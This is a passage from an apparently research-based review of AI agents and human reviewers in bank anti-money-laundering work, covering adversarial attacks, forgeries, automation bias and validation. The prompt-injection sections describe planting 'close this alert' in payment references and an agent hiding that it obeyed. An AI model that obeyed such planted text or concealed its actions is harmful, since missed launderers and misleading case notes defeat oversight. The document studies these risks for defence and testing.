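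Some bank employees have helped criminals launder money, so a secret threshold could leak. Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of a leak at Spar Nord, a large Danish bank where Jensen works. If launderers knew a threshold, there should be unusually many payments just below it and unusually few just above. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the payments away from the threshold, compared it with the number of payments around the threshold, and found no such pattern. The distribution of payments also stayed the same when the bank changed its threshold.

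In simulations, the method clearly detected structuring when launderers split 0.5% of transactions. When they split 0.1%, it detected structuring in a dataset of 250,000 transactions but not in one of 50,000. It would also miss launderers who stay far below any plausible threshold. The result is good evidence that launderers were not widely exploiting a leak at this bank, but weak evidence that few of its customers split payments.

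### How much accuracy classifiers lose

Launderers can mislead statistical models even though these models don't depend on a single threshold. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* that adding a couple of generated transactions to a customer's record was enough to fool a deep-learning model.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested models that detect suspicious patterns in the network of payments between accounts. An attack program changed the recipients of some payments, selecting the changes that would most disrupt the model's predictions. The researchers measured the effect on performance with a score that summarises precision across all levels of recall.

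| | Artificial payment patterns | Simulated bank payments |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the attacker could reroute | Anyone's | Only illicit ones, and only to other criminal accounts |
| Largest share rerouted | 10% of all payments | 50% of illicit payments |
| Effect on the score | Fell from 99% to 80% | Fell by up to a fifth |
| Effect after training the model on such attacks | Fell to about 88% | Fell about as much as the original model's score under random rerouting |

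The second test is more relevant because launderers can't reroute other people's legitimate payments. But the attacker in that test still knew the model's internal settings, could see the whole payment network, and could use every account in the data that had sent or received illicit money, whichever criminal it belonged to. The researchers didn't estimate what the changes would cost. When the attacker rerouted at most 5% of the illicit payments, the score fell by less than 5%, which is probably closer to what one launderer with a few accounts could achieve.

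In other ways the test was too restrictive. Real launderers can add payments and change their amounts, but the attacker in the test couldn't. Almost anyone could afford the couple of extra transactions that fooled the models in the 2021 study, but those models are older, and the study doesn't show that the same method would work on a bank's current system.

Random rerouting did much less damage than targeted rerouting, so most of the harm came from knowing how the model worked. Training the model on attacked data removed most of this advantage, and its score on unaltered payments changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Heijmans and colleagues tested this defence only against the kind of attack they had used in training, so a launderer who did something different might still succeed.

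### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Besides transaction data, an agent reads payment references, invoices, websites and uploaded documents, any of which the customer or a stranger may have written. Someone can plant an instruction in this text, hoping the agent will follow it. This is called indirect prompt injection. An agent that obeyed might close an alert and write a tidy case note that doesn't mention the instruction.

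Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which an attack normally succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer concealed this. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model.

Model developers also publish results, and TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*), VentureBeat and The Decoder report some of them. *LivePI* (2026) compares the channels through which an agent might receive planted text.

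| Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Competition, all 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| Competition, agents that call tools | 4.82% of attempts |
| *LivePI*, instructions in emails | 2.0% to 20.0%, depending on the model |
| OpenAI's tests of three GPT-5.6 models | 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
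| Claude Opus 5, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 using a web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

These figures measure different things, so they don't form a ranking. They suggest, though, that an attack's success depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In *LivePI*, instructions planted in group chats succeeded against every model, although most models resisted instructions planted in shared code snippets.

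Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. Without safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would almost always be enough, so some situations were much harder to exploit than others.

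Newer models seem to be getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Opus 5 in every prompt-injection test the card covers. But progress isn't steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for placing a reassuring headline above results that showed Mythos 5 and its safeguards becoming less effective at blocking such attacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

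None of these tests reproduces a bank's alert review. Competition participants saw the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a launderer can't see the bank's file. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates include many clumsy attempts, which lower the average, and a launderer who finds a method that works can reuse it.

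At the hypothetical bank with a million customers, the agent correctly escalates 540 launderers and wrongly closes the alerts on 60. If all 540 tried to manipulate the agent and 2% succeeded, it would miss about 11 more, fewer than the 60 it already misses through ordinary mistakes. If 57% succeeded, it would miss about 308 more, and manipulation would account for most of the launderers it missed.

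### False explanations and shared weaknesses

A launderer can also mislead the agent without planting an instruction, by giving it false context such as a forged invoice or a website for a business that doesn't exist. A filter that looks for instructions would miss both. None of the rates above covers this kind of deception. It may well be a more serious weakness than planted instructions, because a bank wants its agent to consider innocent explanations. An agent that can clear the grocer because of a stall permit can also clear a launderer who forges one.

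The risk grows when many banks use the same agent. Suppose each false document has a 5% chance of fooling an agent, and a launderer wants to get past the agents at 50 banks. If the agents' mistakes were independent, the launderer would need about 20 attempts at each bank on average, or 1,000 in total. If all 50 banks used an identical agent that always gave the same answer to the same document, about 20 attempts at one bank would produce a document that worked at all of them. The launderer would also fail far fewer times, giving banks fewer chances to notice the scheme.

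Real agents share some weaknesses but not all. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, and tried them on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time. Using different models would therefore give banks only limited protection against the strongest attacks. It would help more against weaker ones, since none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Banks' own instructions and tools should also make their agents differ somewhat.

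### False identities and planted evidence

Criminals also use AI to create false customer identities. In November 2024 FinCEN issued an alert on deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or documents made or altered with AI. It said reports of suspected deepfakes had increased since 2023, and criminals were using false identity documents to open accounts, some of which then received the proceeds of fraud. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international AML standards, raised similar concerns about remote identity checks in a December 2025 paper.

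These alerts are good evidence that the method exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is. FinCEN based its alert partly on suspicious activity reports, and banks may have reported more deepfakes because they had started looking for them. The alert also asked banks to label such reports with a standard term, which makes later counts hard to compare with earlier ones.

A false identity undermines an agent's later work because the agent compares payments with the customer's profile, and payments can match a profile that a criminal invented. If the criminal used a real person's details, any report may name the victim of the identity theft as the suspect.

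The warning signs can also point to innocent people. For example, FinCEN lists a customer asking to switch to another means of communication because of technical problems during a live identity check. This might indicate a deepfake, but someone with a bad internet connection would do the same.

Someone can also plant evidence to get another person flagged. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime warns that criminals use AI-made media to discredit or blackmail people. A documented cryptocurrency case didn't require AI. In August 2022, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency to hide its origin. An unknown person then used the service to send small sums to celebrities and industry figures, who couldn't refuse them. Aave, a lending service, temporarily blocked some recipients from its website because its screening software had linked them to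 Tornado Cash. The Treasury later said it wouldn't prioritise enforcing its reporting rules against people who had received such sums without asking for them.

Agents could easily make this kind of mistake. An agent that named nearly every transfer it retrieved, as happened in the ATO case in AMLBench, would implicate almost anyone a criminal chose to send money to. Accusations planted on the web could also mislead agents. An agent that gives too much weight to unproven allegations, as some did in KYBench, will probably also give too much weight to an allegation that a business rival has paid someone to publish.

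Banks can reduce the risk from planted evidence by giving more weight to what customers do than to what others do to them. Receiving suspicious money is weak evidence, while quickly passing it on is stronger. The rule isn't perfect, since people who let criminals use their accounts may also claim the money arrived unexpectedly. Nobody knows how often people plant evidence, partly because the victim of a secret report can't find out about it.

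### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence against planted instructions is to treat outside text only as data. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. For example, a separate program could extract the amount, date and payee from an invoice and pass only those to the agent.

This protection can also hide evidence that helps honest customers. If the grocer paid the fair's organisers with the reference "summer stall", those words might be the best evidence in her favour, but an agent that sees only amounts, dates and payees wouldn't see them. The bank could pass the reference on as a quotation that the agent can use as evidence, without letting it trigger an action. The agent might still believe a false reference, but it couldn't close the alert just because the reference contained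 an instruction to do so.

Banks should also use ordinary code to add amounts and compare dates. It costs little, and text in an invoice can't make it treat $35,200 as $20,000. But code applies a rule even when the data is wrong, as Huyut's fixed rule did with the faulty dates of birth. A correct total also doesn't show that an invoice is genuine.

Checking an important fact against a second source helps catch forgeries if that source is independent. Suppose a forged document fools the agent 20% of the time and a forger can also corrupt the second source 10% of the time. If the two failures are independent, only 2% of forgeries get through. But if the second source is a website that the forger also made, the figure could stay near 20%. An official register or a call to the fair's organisers would be better, though a call may reveal that the bank is investigating the grocer. Requiring a second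 source also disadvantages refugees and people who work informally, who often have none to offer.

Random audits are useful because launderers can't learn to avoid them. The agent at the invented bank closes 9,051 alerts, 60 of them on launderers. If people re-examined a random 5%, they would review about 450 alerts, including about three on launderers. This would cost $4,500 to $13,600 if each review took as much work as clearing a false alarm. If a new method had fooled the agent in 10 cases, the audit would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them. With 50 such cases, the chance would be 92%. The reviewers would still have to recognise the method, which is harder if they read only the agent's summary. For every launderer in the audit, they would also look again at the finances of about 150 innocent customers.

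### Whether secrecy stops launderers or protects mistakes

Banks often argue that launderers would exploit any reasons banks gave to customers. Customers reply that secrecy lets banks avoid correcting their own mistakes. The ban on tipping off stops banks from telling customers that a report exists, but banks have more choice about what to say when they question a payment or close an account.

The studies give the banks' argument some support. Attacks on the classifier did much more damage when the attacker knew how the model worked. Jensen and colleagues found no sign that launderers had discovered Spar Nord's secret thresholds, even though customers could see which payments caused trouble. A bank therefore has good reason not to publish its thresholds or the details of its model.

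That is a weak argument for refusing to discuss the facts of a case. The grocer already knows what she deposited, so asking her where the cash came from reveals little about how the bank found her. Secrecy may also burden her more than it burdens a launderer, because a launderer with 20 accounts can compare the ones the bank froze with the ones it left alone, while she has only one. Errors last longer when the people affected don't know about them. Finsbury Park Mosque, for example, couldn't challenge its false terrorism listing until it found out about it.

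Asking customers for an explanation gives launderers an opportunity to lie. Suppose the invented bank questions all 1,539 customers whom the agent escalates and drops the cases of those who give a convincing answer. If 60% of the innocent customers and 10% of the launderers do so, the bank clears 599 innocent people and lets 54 launderers go, or about 11 innocent people for each launderer. If convincing forgeries let half of the launderers through, the bank would let 270 go, or about two innocent people cleared for each launderer.

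Nobody seems to have measured either rate at a real bank. As forgeries get cheaper, the case for hearing the customer's side will depend more on whether the bank verifies what she says.

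## Studies of people who check automated accusations

OnePay and Stripe leave every final decision to a person, and some laws require meaningful human intervention in automated decisions. This protects customers only if the person notices the agent's mistakes.

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which bank analysts receive an agent's recommendations on AML alerts, some with planted errors. The closest experiments come from medicine, where professionals also judge individual cases with advice from a model.

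### How often professionals accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between following incorrect advice and missing a problem that the machine didn't flag. An analyst makes the first kind of error by approving an unjustified report on the grocer, and the second by not noticing that the agent never looked for the grocer's payment to the fair's organisers.

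*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, they lowered those scores by about 28 points on average.

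That trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals, suggests that it is. It reports that incorrect recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI, although correct ones helped a great deal.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what makes wrong advice convincing. Their 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could change their own. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was right and the model wrong, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the model kept their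 correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought that at least one did kept it in only 8 of 23.

These numbers are small, and some questions may have been confusing enough to cause both a plausible citation and a change of mind. But the finding is worrying for banks that rely on citations to keep reviewers alert, because the false alarms in KYBench also had genuine sources.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were staged and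 contained far more errors than a usable product would, so accuracy should fall less in real use.

Other studies found much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting an AI error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. However, the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so pathologists adopted about one in ten of its errors. A bank should calculate its reviewers' error rate as a share of the agent's errors rather than of all cases, because the share of all cases falls whenever the agent improves, even if reviewers check nothing.

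*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors in real consultations simply copied a model's assessments. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who worked without the tool. But these doctors had the patient in front of them, whereas an analyst may know a customer only through the agent's file.

The severity of automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part in the study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four used experts doing realistic tasks, while most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. Bank analysts are experts doing their own job, which is a reason to expect less automation bias from them than the worst experiments found.

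*AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025) reports the only experiment covered here with AML staff. In it, 52 employees of a Georgian bank each completed four tasks, such as reviewing a contract in Slovak and searching for adverse news about a company, two with a language model and two without. Accuracy averaged 83.9% with the model and 78.3% without, and the time per task fell from 28.5 to 13.8 minutes. This is good evidence that a model helps with documents, particularly foreign ones. But the experiment didn't test whether staff catch errors, since nobody had to decide an alert and the thesis describes no planted errors.

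### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare count of wrong accusations with and without human involvement. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS, which was not a language model, to identify fraud in benefit claims and impose penalties. One of the system's main errors came from averaging a worker's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden March earnings.

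Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results of the state's later review of 62,784 fraud cases that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases the computer had decided alone, and 44% in the 22,589 cases the computer had referred to an investigator.

Many accounts, including one by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), give the error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that examined only some of the cases.

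The review counted only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so the 44% leaves out any false accusation that an investigator rejected and can't show how much investigators reduced the error rate. Suppose that 85% of the accusations sent to investigators were also wrong. If investigators upheld all 150 justified accusations in every 1,000 and 118 of the 850 unjustified ones, 44% of the upheld accusations would be wrong, and investigators would have caught 86% of the errors. But if the computer sent them stronger cases, of which only 44% were wrong, they could have produced the same figure by approving everything.

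A reversal didn't always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. In most reversed cases, the agency decided that it had overpaid someone who hadn't intended fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own work, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

The comparison does show that human involvement did not prevent fraud findings that the agency later withdrew in roughly 9,900 cases, counting repeat cases. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim count by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. Averaged wages led to 72% of the reversals. Staff had averaged wages just as the computer did, so their review did not expose the error. Another 15% came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

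Both problems could recur at a bank, where the analyst may follow the same policy as the agent and never speak to the customer. Corrections can also be slow. In 2019 Michigan was still looking for about 500 people it owed refunds, according to *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (State of Michigan, 2019).

### Three minutes for each decision

An analyst who signs off 150 agent decisions in a 7.5-hour day has three minutes for each. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, she has to find three errors among the 150. Working by hand at the pace of Bagashvili's employees, she could redo only about 16 tasks a day. Three minutes is enough to compare the amounts in a draft with the ledger, but hardly enough to search for records the agent never opened.

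Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 5% of the correct ones, while her colleague approves every decision without reading it.

| | Careful analyst | Colleague who approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected each day (of 3) | 2.4 | 0 |
| Sound decisions overturned each day (of 147) | 7.4 | 0 |
| Final decisions that are right | 94.7% | 98% |

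Three quarters of the careful analyst's objections are mistaken, and a bank that scored reviewers on overall accuracy would rate her below her colleague. She would score higher than him only if she overturned fewer than 1.6% of the sound decisions. Yet only she protects anyone from the agent's errors. The bank needs to know which errors she corrects and how much harm her mistaken objections do, since an unnecessary second look at a case is much less harmful than a false report.

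A more accurate agent makes the reviewer's task harder in one respect, because she gets little practice at recognising errors. If only 0.2% of the agent's decisions were wrong, she would encounter an error about once every three days. Older research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to.

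The software can also discourage reviewers from objecting. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If approving a recommendation takes one click but rejecting it requires a written justification, the bank should expect too many approvals. It could instead require a short reason for either decision.

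### How consistent analysts are without an agent

Human analysts make more mistakes than criticism of AI agents may suggest. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) analyses decisions on 1,000 real anti-money-laundering alerts with known answers, 19.2% of which needed escalating. Junior investigators were right 74.7% of the time on average, and senior investigators 84.0%. Individual rates ranged from 64% to 85% among juniors and from 68% to 90% among seniors, so the outcome for a customer depended partly on who reviewed the alert.

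Closing every alert without reading it would have been right 80.8% of the time, more often than the average junior investigator, but it would have missed every launderer. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis don't report the investigators' misses and false alarms separately, so it is unclear which were more common. They also don't explain how the bank determined the right answers.

At these rates, two senior investigators who made their mistakes independently would agree on about 73% of alerts, and two juniors on about 62%. By comparison, the models in L1 AML Bench agreed with human analysts 65% of the time. The comparison is rough because the alerts were different and because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, which would raise the investigators' agreement above these estimates.

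Specialists also disagree about whether an AI's reasoning is sound. For *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a junior and a senior anti-money-laundering practitioner judged 28 written analyses by language models. The junior practitioner passed 96% of the analyses on matching transactions to a laundering pattern, and the senior passed 68%. A language researcher passed 54%, partly because of a different reading of the instructions. Agreement among the three was barely better than chance. A bank's assessment of its agent could therefore change greatly with the reviewer.

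One remedy is to ask several people. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis studied a procedure that keeps collecting votes until one answer leads by a set margin. If each voter is right with probability p, the final answer is right with probability

r^m / (1 + r^m), where r = p / (1 − p)

and m is the margin. With senior investigators and a margin of three, this gives 99.3% accuracy for an average of 4.35 votes per alert. The calculation treats all alerts as equally difficult and all votes as independent. If only 40% of investigators would correctly clear the grocer, the same procedure would clear her just 23% of the time, because voting reinforces a mistake that most people make. Simulations with voters who were right 75% of the time showed the cost of influence. When each voter had a 30% chance of copying the previous one, accuracy fell from about 96% to 88%. Reviewers who have all read the same agent's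 recommendation could easily influence one another's answers in a similar way, even if they never speak.

### Which review designs have evidence behind them

*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which making people decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance on it. But all the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and many still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

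*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 clinicians that compared seeing the AI's opinion before deciding with seeing it after. Those who saw it first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so clinicians saw few AI errors, and the trial is a weak test of whether deciding first helps people catch them.

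In the trial, the AI also seemed to be influenced by the clinician's answer when the clinician went first, even though it had been told to analyse the case independently. A bank that wants two independent opinions should keep the analyst's view from the agent as well. The analyst would probably have time to work unaided on only some cases. At the pace of Bagashvili's employees, 5% of the 150 cases would take almost half the analyst's day.

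Requiring the agent to show evidence against its own recommendation is sensible because it gives the reviewer grounds to disagree. But none of these studies tests this requirement, and the evidence on written explanations in general is discouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but were no more accurate. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that adding a model's analysis made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than solving the whole task. A link to the grocer's stall permit would be easier to check than a paragraph about her risk profile.

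The best result against planted errors comes from a trial that included warnings on individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the accuracy figure. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, because they may make the same natural errors.

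Sending people only the uncertain cases would give them more time for each one. If the analyst received the 15 least certain of the 150 decisions, she would have half an hour for each. But if one of the three errors were among the 135 confident decisions, she could catch at most two. *Adaptive Workflow Allocation in Human–Machine Cooperative Anti-Money Laundering Operations* proposes assigning alerts according to the model's confidence and the analysts' fatigue and workload, but tests this only in simulation. A related rule tested in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* missed most of the agent's errors. A bank that uses this design therefore also needs people to check a random sample of the confident decisions.

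A bank can measure whether reviewers are paying attention by mixing known test cases into their queue. The investigators in Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis's data knew that they would receive such cases, but not which ones they were. None of these studies shows that the tests make people more careful. But the tests let the bank estimate how often a reviewer catches errors, which it can't do from ordinary work because it doesn't know which decisions are wrong. Five faulty test cases a day would take the analyst 15 minutes and add up to 100 after 20 days. If she caught 70 of them, her true rate would probably lie between about 60% and 80%. The test cases have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, including true statements that leave out an innocent explanation, or she may learn to catch only wrong sums.

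## How to validate an agent before and during use

Human reviewers miss some of an agent's mistakes, so a bank has to find out how many the agent makes. Validation is independent testing of whether the agent does the job the bank uses it for, before the bank starts relying on it and throughout its use. Nobody seems to have published a complete validation of an AML agent with its results. Most of the methods come from older bank software, medicine and research on agents in other fields.

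### The task and the test cases

The bank should first write down what the agent may do. "Reviewing alerts" is too vague to test. A narrower task might be to close cash alerts on small-business accounts that are at least a year old and to escalate everything else. Closing a sanctions alert would then be an error even if the customer is innocent. The bank should also list the records the agent must open before it closes an alert, so that testers can count a skipped record as a mistake.

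A bank can draw test cases from past alerts, but it can't treat the analysts' decisions on them as the correct answers, because some of those decisions were wrong. Instead, several experts should judge each case without seeing the original decision or one another's answers.

Expert reviewers will often disagree. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), medical experts agreed directly on only 65% of 500 items, although about three quarters of their disagreements were trivial. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), pairs of clinicians in one group agreed on 61% to 73% of machine-raised alerts. Clear marking rules help reviewers apply the same standard. One of the three people who rated analyses for *AMLworld-Compact* marked a step as failed whenever the final verdict was wrong, while the other two judged the step separately.

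When experts disagree about a test case, asking another expert to settle it doesn't make the answer certain. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical texts, found low agreement even among the people who settled disputes. A bank should therefore keep the cases on which its experts remain split, since removing them would make the test easier than the real work. It should also check that the agent doesn't close these cases.

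Experts who read the same file also lack the information missing from it. For some cases, the bank should therefore gather information beyond the file, and it should accept "ask the customer" as a correct answer.

A random sample of alerts contains too few launderers to test how often the agent misses them. At the hypothetical bank with a million customers, 600 random alerts would include about 34 launderers, so the bank should add suspicious cases from other years. It should also add artificial cases with known answers, since a check of that kind exposed the faulty dates in Huyut's test.

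The bank should then set its pass limits before anyone sees the results, or it may choose limits that the agent happens to meet. It needs separate limits for misses and false alarms. For example, it might let the agent miss up to 5% of the launderers in the test and escalate up to 8% of the innocent customers. The invented bank's agent, which gets 10% of each group wrong, would exceed both limits. Naik and colleagues store the type of crime, the language and the length of the evidence with each test case, so testers can see whether a good average hides poor results on one kind of case.

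### One case, run many ways

An agent may decide the same case differently if it runs again. The bank can often test for this without knowing the right decision, by comparing the agent's outputs with one another.

| Test | What the bank does to the grocer's case | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Runs it eight times unchanged | The decision changes |
| Rewording | Rephrases the instructions without changing their meaning | The decision changes |
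| One fact changed | Adds the stall permit to the file | The draft still accuses her of structuring |
| Name swapped | Gives her a name typical of another ethnic group | The decision or the list of warning signs changes |
| Missing record | Makes the news search fail | The draft reports that there was no adverse news |
| Planted instruction | Adds "close this alert" to a payment reference | The agent closes the alert |

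The changed-fact test is the counterfactual check from *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*. The name-swap test should use the fairness measures the bank has chosen for its customer groups.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic cases, half of them compliance alerts. On average, 94–95% of the runs on a case gave the most common decision. When one of the three runs differs, agreement on that case falls to 67%, so this average means that the decision changed in roughly one case in six, if the splits were two to one. Ahn and colleagues found about the same for the most consistent agent in KYBench.

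The agents' searches varied much more. Only 45–52% of runs followed the most common path, defined as the same tool calls, inputs and results. Many of these differences are probably harmless, since any change of wording counts as a new path. But in a case about faulty data, one run searched for earlier cases and found none, while the other two used a different search term and found a record of 50. All three runs escalated the case. An agent reviewing the grocer's account could find last summer's deposits in one run and miss them in the next.

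An agent can be consistent and still be wrong. Khatchadourian tested two AI checkers that decided whether a banking assistant could carry out an action. One repeated its verdicts 98.7% of the time but followed the written rules in only 54.5% of its decisions. The other repeated its verdicts less often, 93.1% of the time, but followed the rules in 82.6% of its decisions.

Consistency figures also depend on the number of runs per case. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) calculates that if an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A supplier can therefore make the same agent look much more consistent by running each case three times instead of eight. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports perfectly repeatable output from some smaller models on financial tasks,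 but a bank would still have to test whether that output was right.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general assistant and customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. Most models handled failing tools and new formats well, but many were sensitive to rewording. When a bank tests how an agent handles a failed tool, the agent should pass only if it reports the failure. If a sanctions search times out and the agent carries on as though it had found no match, the review will look complete.

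One existing test of how agents handle planted instructions measures how often attacks succeed, and how useful the agent is with and without an attack (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). The bank needs all three measures, because an agent that escalated every case with an unusual payment reference would resist the attacks but treat many honest customers as suspects.

### From a silent trial to limited use

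In a silent trial, the agent works on live alerts, but analysts don't see its output and customers aren't affected by it. Experts then judge every alert on which the agent and the analyst disagreed, plus a random sample of those on which they agreed. The sample matters because the agent and the analyst may have made the same mistake, as Michigan's computer and its staff did when they averaged wages.

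A silent trial can't show how analysts behave once they see the agent's recommendations, so the bank should measure that in the next stage. It could start with one type of alert, let the agent recommend while people decide, and mix faulty test cases into the analysts' queue. The agent should close alerts alone only if it has passed testing on that type of alert. For example, passing on cash alerts shouldn't allow it to close alerts about foreign transfers. Rabanser and colleagues likewise recommend minimum scores before an agent leaves its pilot and stricter requirements the more it does alone.

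### How many closed alerts to check

Once the agent closes alerts alone, people have to keep checking a random sample of them. Suppose a share p of the closures are misses. The chance that a sample of n closures contains none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, finding no misses in a sample of 600 closures supports the claim that fewer than 0.5% of closures are misses. If the agent closes 100,000 alerts a year, that still allows for up to 500 misses.

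Requiring no misses in a sample of 600 closures can also fail a good agent. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, will fail nearly half the time. The bank can avoid this by checking more closures and allowing a few misses.

| Misses allowed | Closures to check for "below 0.5%" | Chance that an agent with a 0.1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% |
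| 3 | 1,550 | 93% |

The limit on wrongly closed alerts has to reflect how many of the alerts concern launderers. If only 0.4% of some type of alert do, an agent that closed all of them unread would still meet a limit of 0.5%. The bank therefore also needs to test what share of launderers the agent catches, using known cases of laundering. By the same rule, if the agent misses none of 60 such cases, that supports the claim that it misses fewer than 5% of launderers like those in the test.

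*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups such as age groups. Setting a separate limit for each subgroup requires a much larger total sample. Suppose the bank wants a limit of 0.5% for each of five types of alert in each of four customer groups. It must check 600 closures for each of the 20 combinations, or 12,000 in total. If it wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold at once, it needs about 1,200 for each, or 24,000 in total. If it spread only 600 checks evenly across the combinations, each would get 30, and finding no errors in those 30 would only support a limit of 10%. For a small group with 200 closures a year, the bank can check them all.

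All this assumes that the reviewers recognise a miss when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If reviewers recognise only 80% of misses, a clean sample of 600 supports a limit of about 0.6%, not 0.5%. Reviewers may also call sound closures wrong. A formula described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) corrects for both:

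true miss rate = (r + s − 1) / (s + d − 1)

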